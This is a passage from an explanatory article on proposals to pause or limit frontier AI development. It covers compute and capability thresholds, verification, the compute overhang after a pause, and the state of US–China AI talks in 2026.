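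The argument fails for unregistered chips, because they send no reports. The delay in detecting a violation then depends on spies and satellites, and Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search for violations much as they do with nuclear technology. Even immediate detection does not help if the complying side would not restart development, as in Gan's scenario, where an open race is too dangerous to resume.

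### Where is the line?

Critics of a moratorium can fairly ask what would have to stop. In 1959, American officials could not agree on what counted as a nuclear test, and AI developers would have many more borderline cases. Testing a model, repairing a flaw and training a successor can all use the same chips and staff.

Amodei says his rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves the threshold to a regulator and gives no compute or capability figure, so smaller developers could be subject to rules that the largest companies helped write. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the public is watching this debate closely.

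OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, answered Amodei on the same day by proposing a different limit, on how far a system's intelligence may exceed that of humans. A company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing each threshold. They suggest measuring intelligence by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their scores are hard to compare. The proposal also leaves open what government would do and what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

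A limit on the number of calculations is cruder but easier to check. Aarne and Petrie accept that any technical threshold will be imperfect and argue that the parties should monitor and renegotiate it over time. That seems the best available answer, though each renegotiation would give a dissatisfied party a chance to reopen the whole bargain.

### Progress that inspectors cannot see

Researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, and they can test many of these ideas in small experiments. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, then after five years a developer that obeys a fixed limit on training compute could get results that would have required 32 times as much compute at the start.

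Anthropic's delay shows the problem on a small scale. Amodei acknowledges that the company's smaller experiments continue and will make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time.

Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. This closes the gap in principle, but restrictions on research would be much harder to verify than limits on training runs, because the work may need only a few chips and some of it happens in researchers' heads. Plan A would instead make research transparent, so that both sides could see unexpected progress and neither could easily use it alone. But transparency would also help the follower copy the leader, so the United States would give up part of its lead in exchange for reassurance.

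### Compute saved for the restart

When a pause in training ends, the race may resume much faster than before. Plan A's pause lasts five years. If compute kept doubling every six months during that time, each side would restart with about 1,000 times as much as it had at the beginning. If, as Gan assumes, research capacity grows half as fast as compute, research would run 32 times as fast. By the same formula, a follower six months behind would need only about one month to overtake a leader that was still waiting.

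These figures extend an illustrative model well beyond the period it was built for, and nobody expects chip factories to keep up that rate indefinitely. But they show that a long pause has to cover chips as well as training. Plan A provides for counting chips and auditing data centres, which would let each side see how large the other's stock had become but would not reduce either stock. The parties could limit construction, or release the compute in agreed stages after the restart. Chips with built-in guarantees might eventually enforce those stages.

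Amodei prefers capability limits to compute limits. But capability limits would let companies keep buying chips while they worked on safeguards, so they would resume with more compute than they had when they stopped.

### Countries and companies outside the deal

American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead in frontier AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This objection applies most directly to a law that binds only American companies.

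The fear may be justified even for someone who cares only about safety. In Gan's model, when the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling or a delay before new models can help with research lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall risk to the world. Both rules slow the leader mainly in the late stages of development, when the follower can catch up and have very capable models of its own. They resemble the rules that the AI Futures Project and Amodei propose for the United States. The result comes from one set of assumed numbers, including that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, but it suggests that a domestic law needs international cooperation to make the world safer.

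In reply, Amodei calls partly for global cooperation and partly for keeping advanced chips from China. Both could protect the American lead during a slowdown, but the chip controls make cooperation harder. Limits on chip supply are more promising when applied to countries outside an American–Chinese agreement. Aarne and Petrie think some actors could still find small amounts of unregistered compute, but probably not enough to undermine control of the most powerful models. This will become less reassuring as training becomes more efficient.

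### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

AI talks were among the main results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced them as a formal outcome, but Washington had not issued a matching statement when Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The White House and Beijing issued matching statements in September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each announces a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House text does not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S.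 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

Neither text limits training, compute or model capabilities. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned at the time that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump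 favoured minimal safeguards, but when reporters asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

The channel could still be useful if the two countries ever paused. If violations trigger an automatic response, a false alarm is dangerous, and a quick explanation might prevent one. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of AI agents breaking into sensitive infrastructure, where it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. But a government that is cheating can use the channel to deny it, so inspection would still be necessary.

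The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. This would begin the work that "Pacing the Frontier" requested, without committing either government to stop anything. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as The Straits Times reported. Writing in Foreign Affairs on 3 December, Robert Trager of Oxford University also saw little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of development. He proposes an international body to set AI standards, modelled on those that govern global finance. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami later in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
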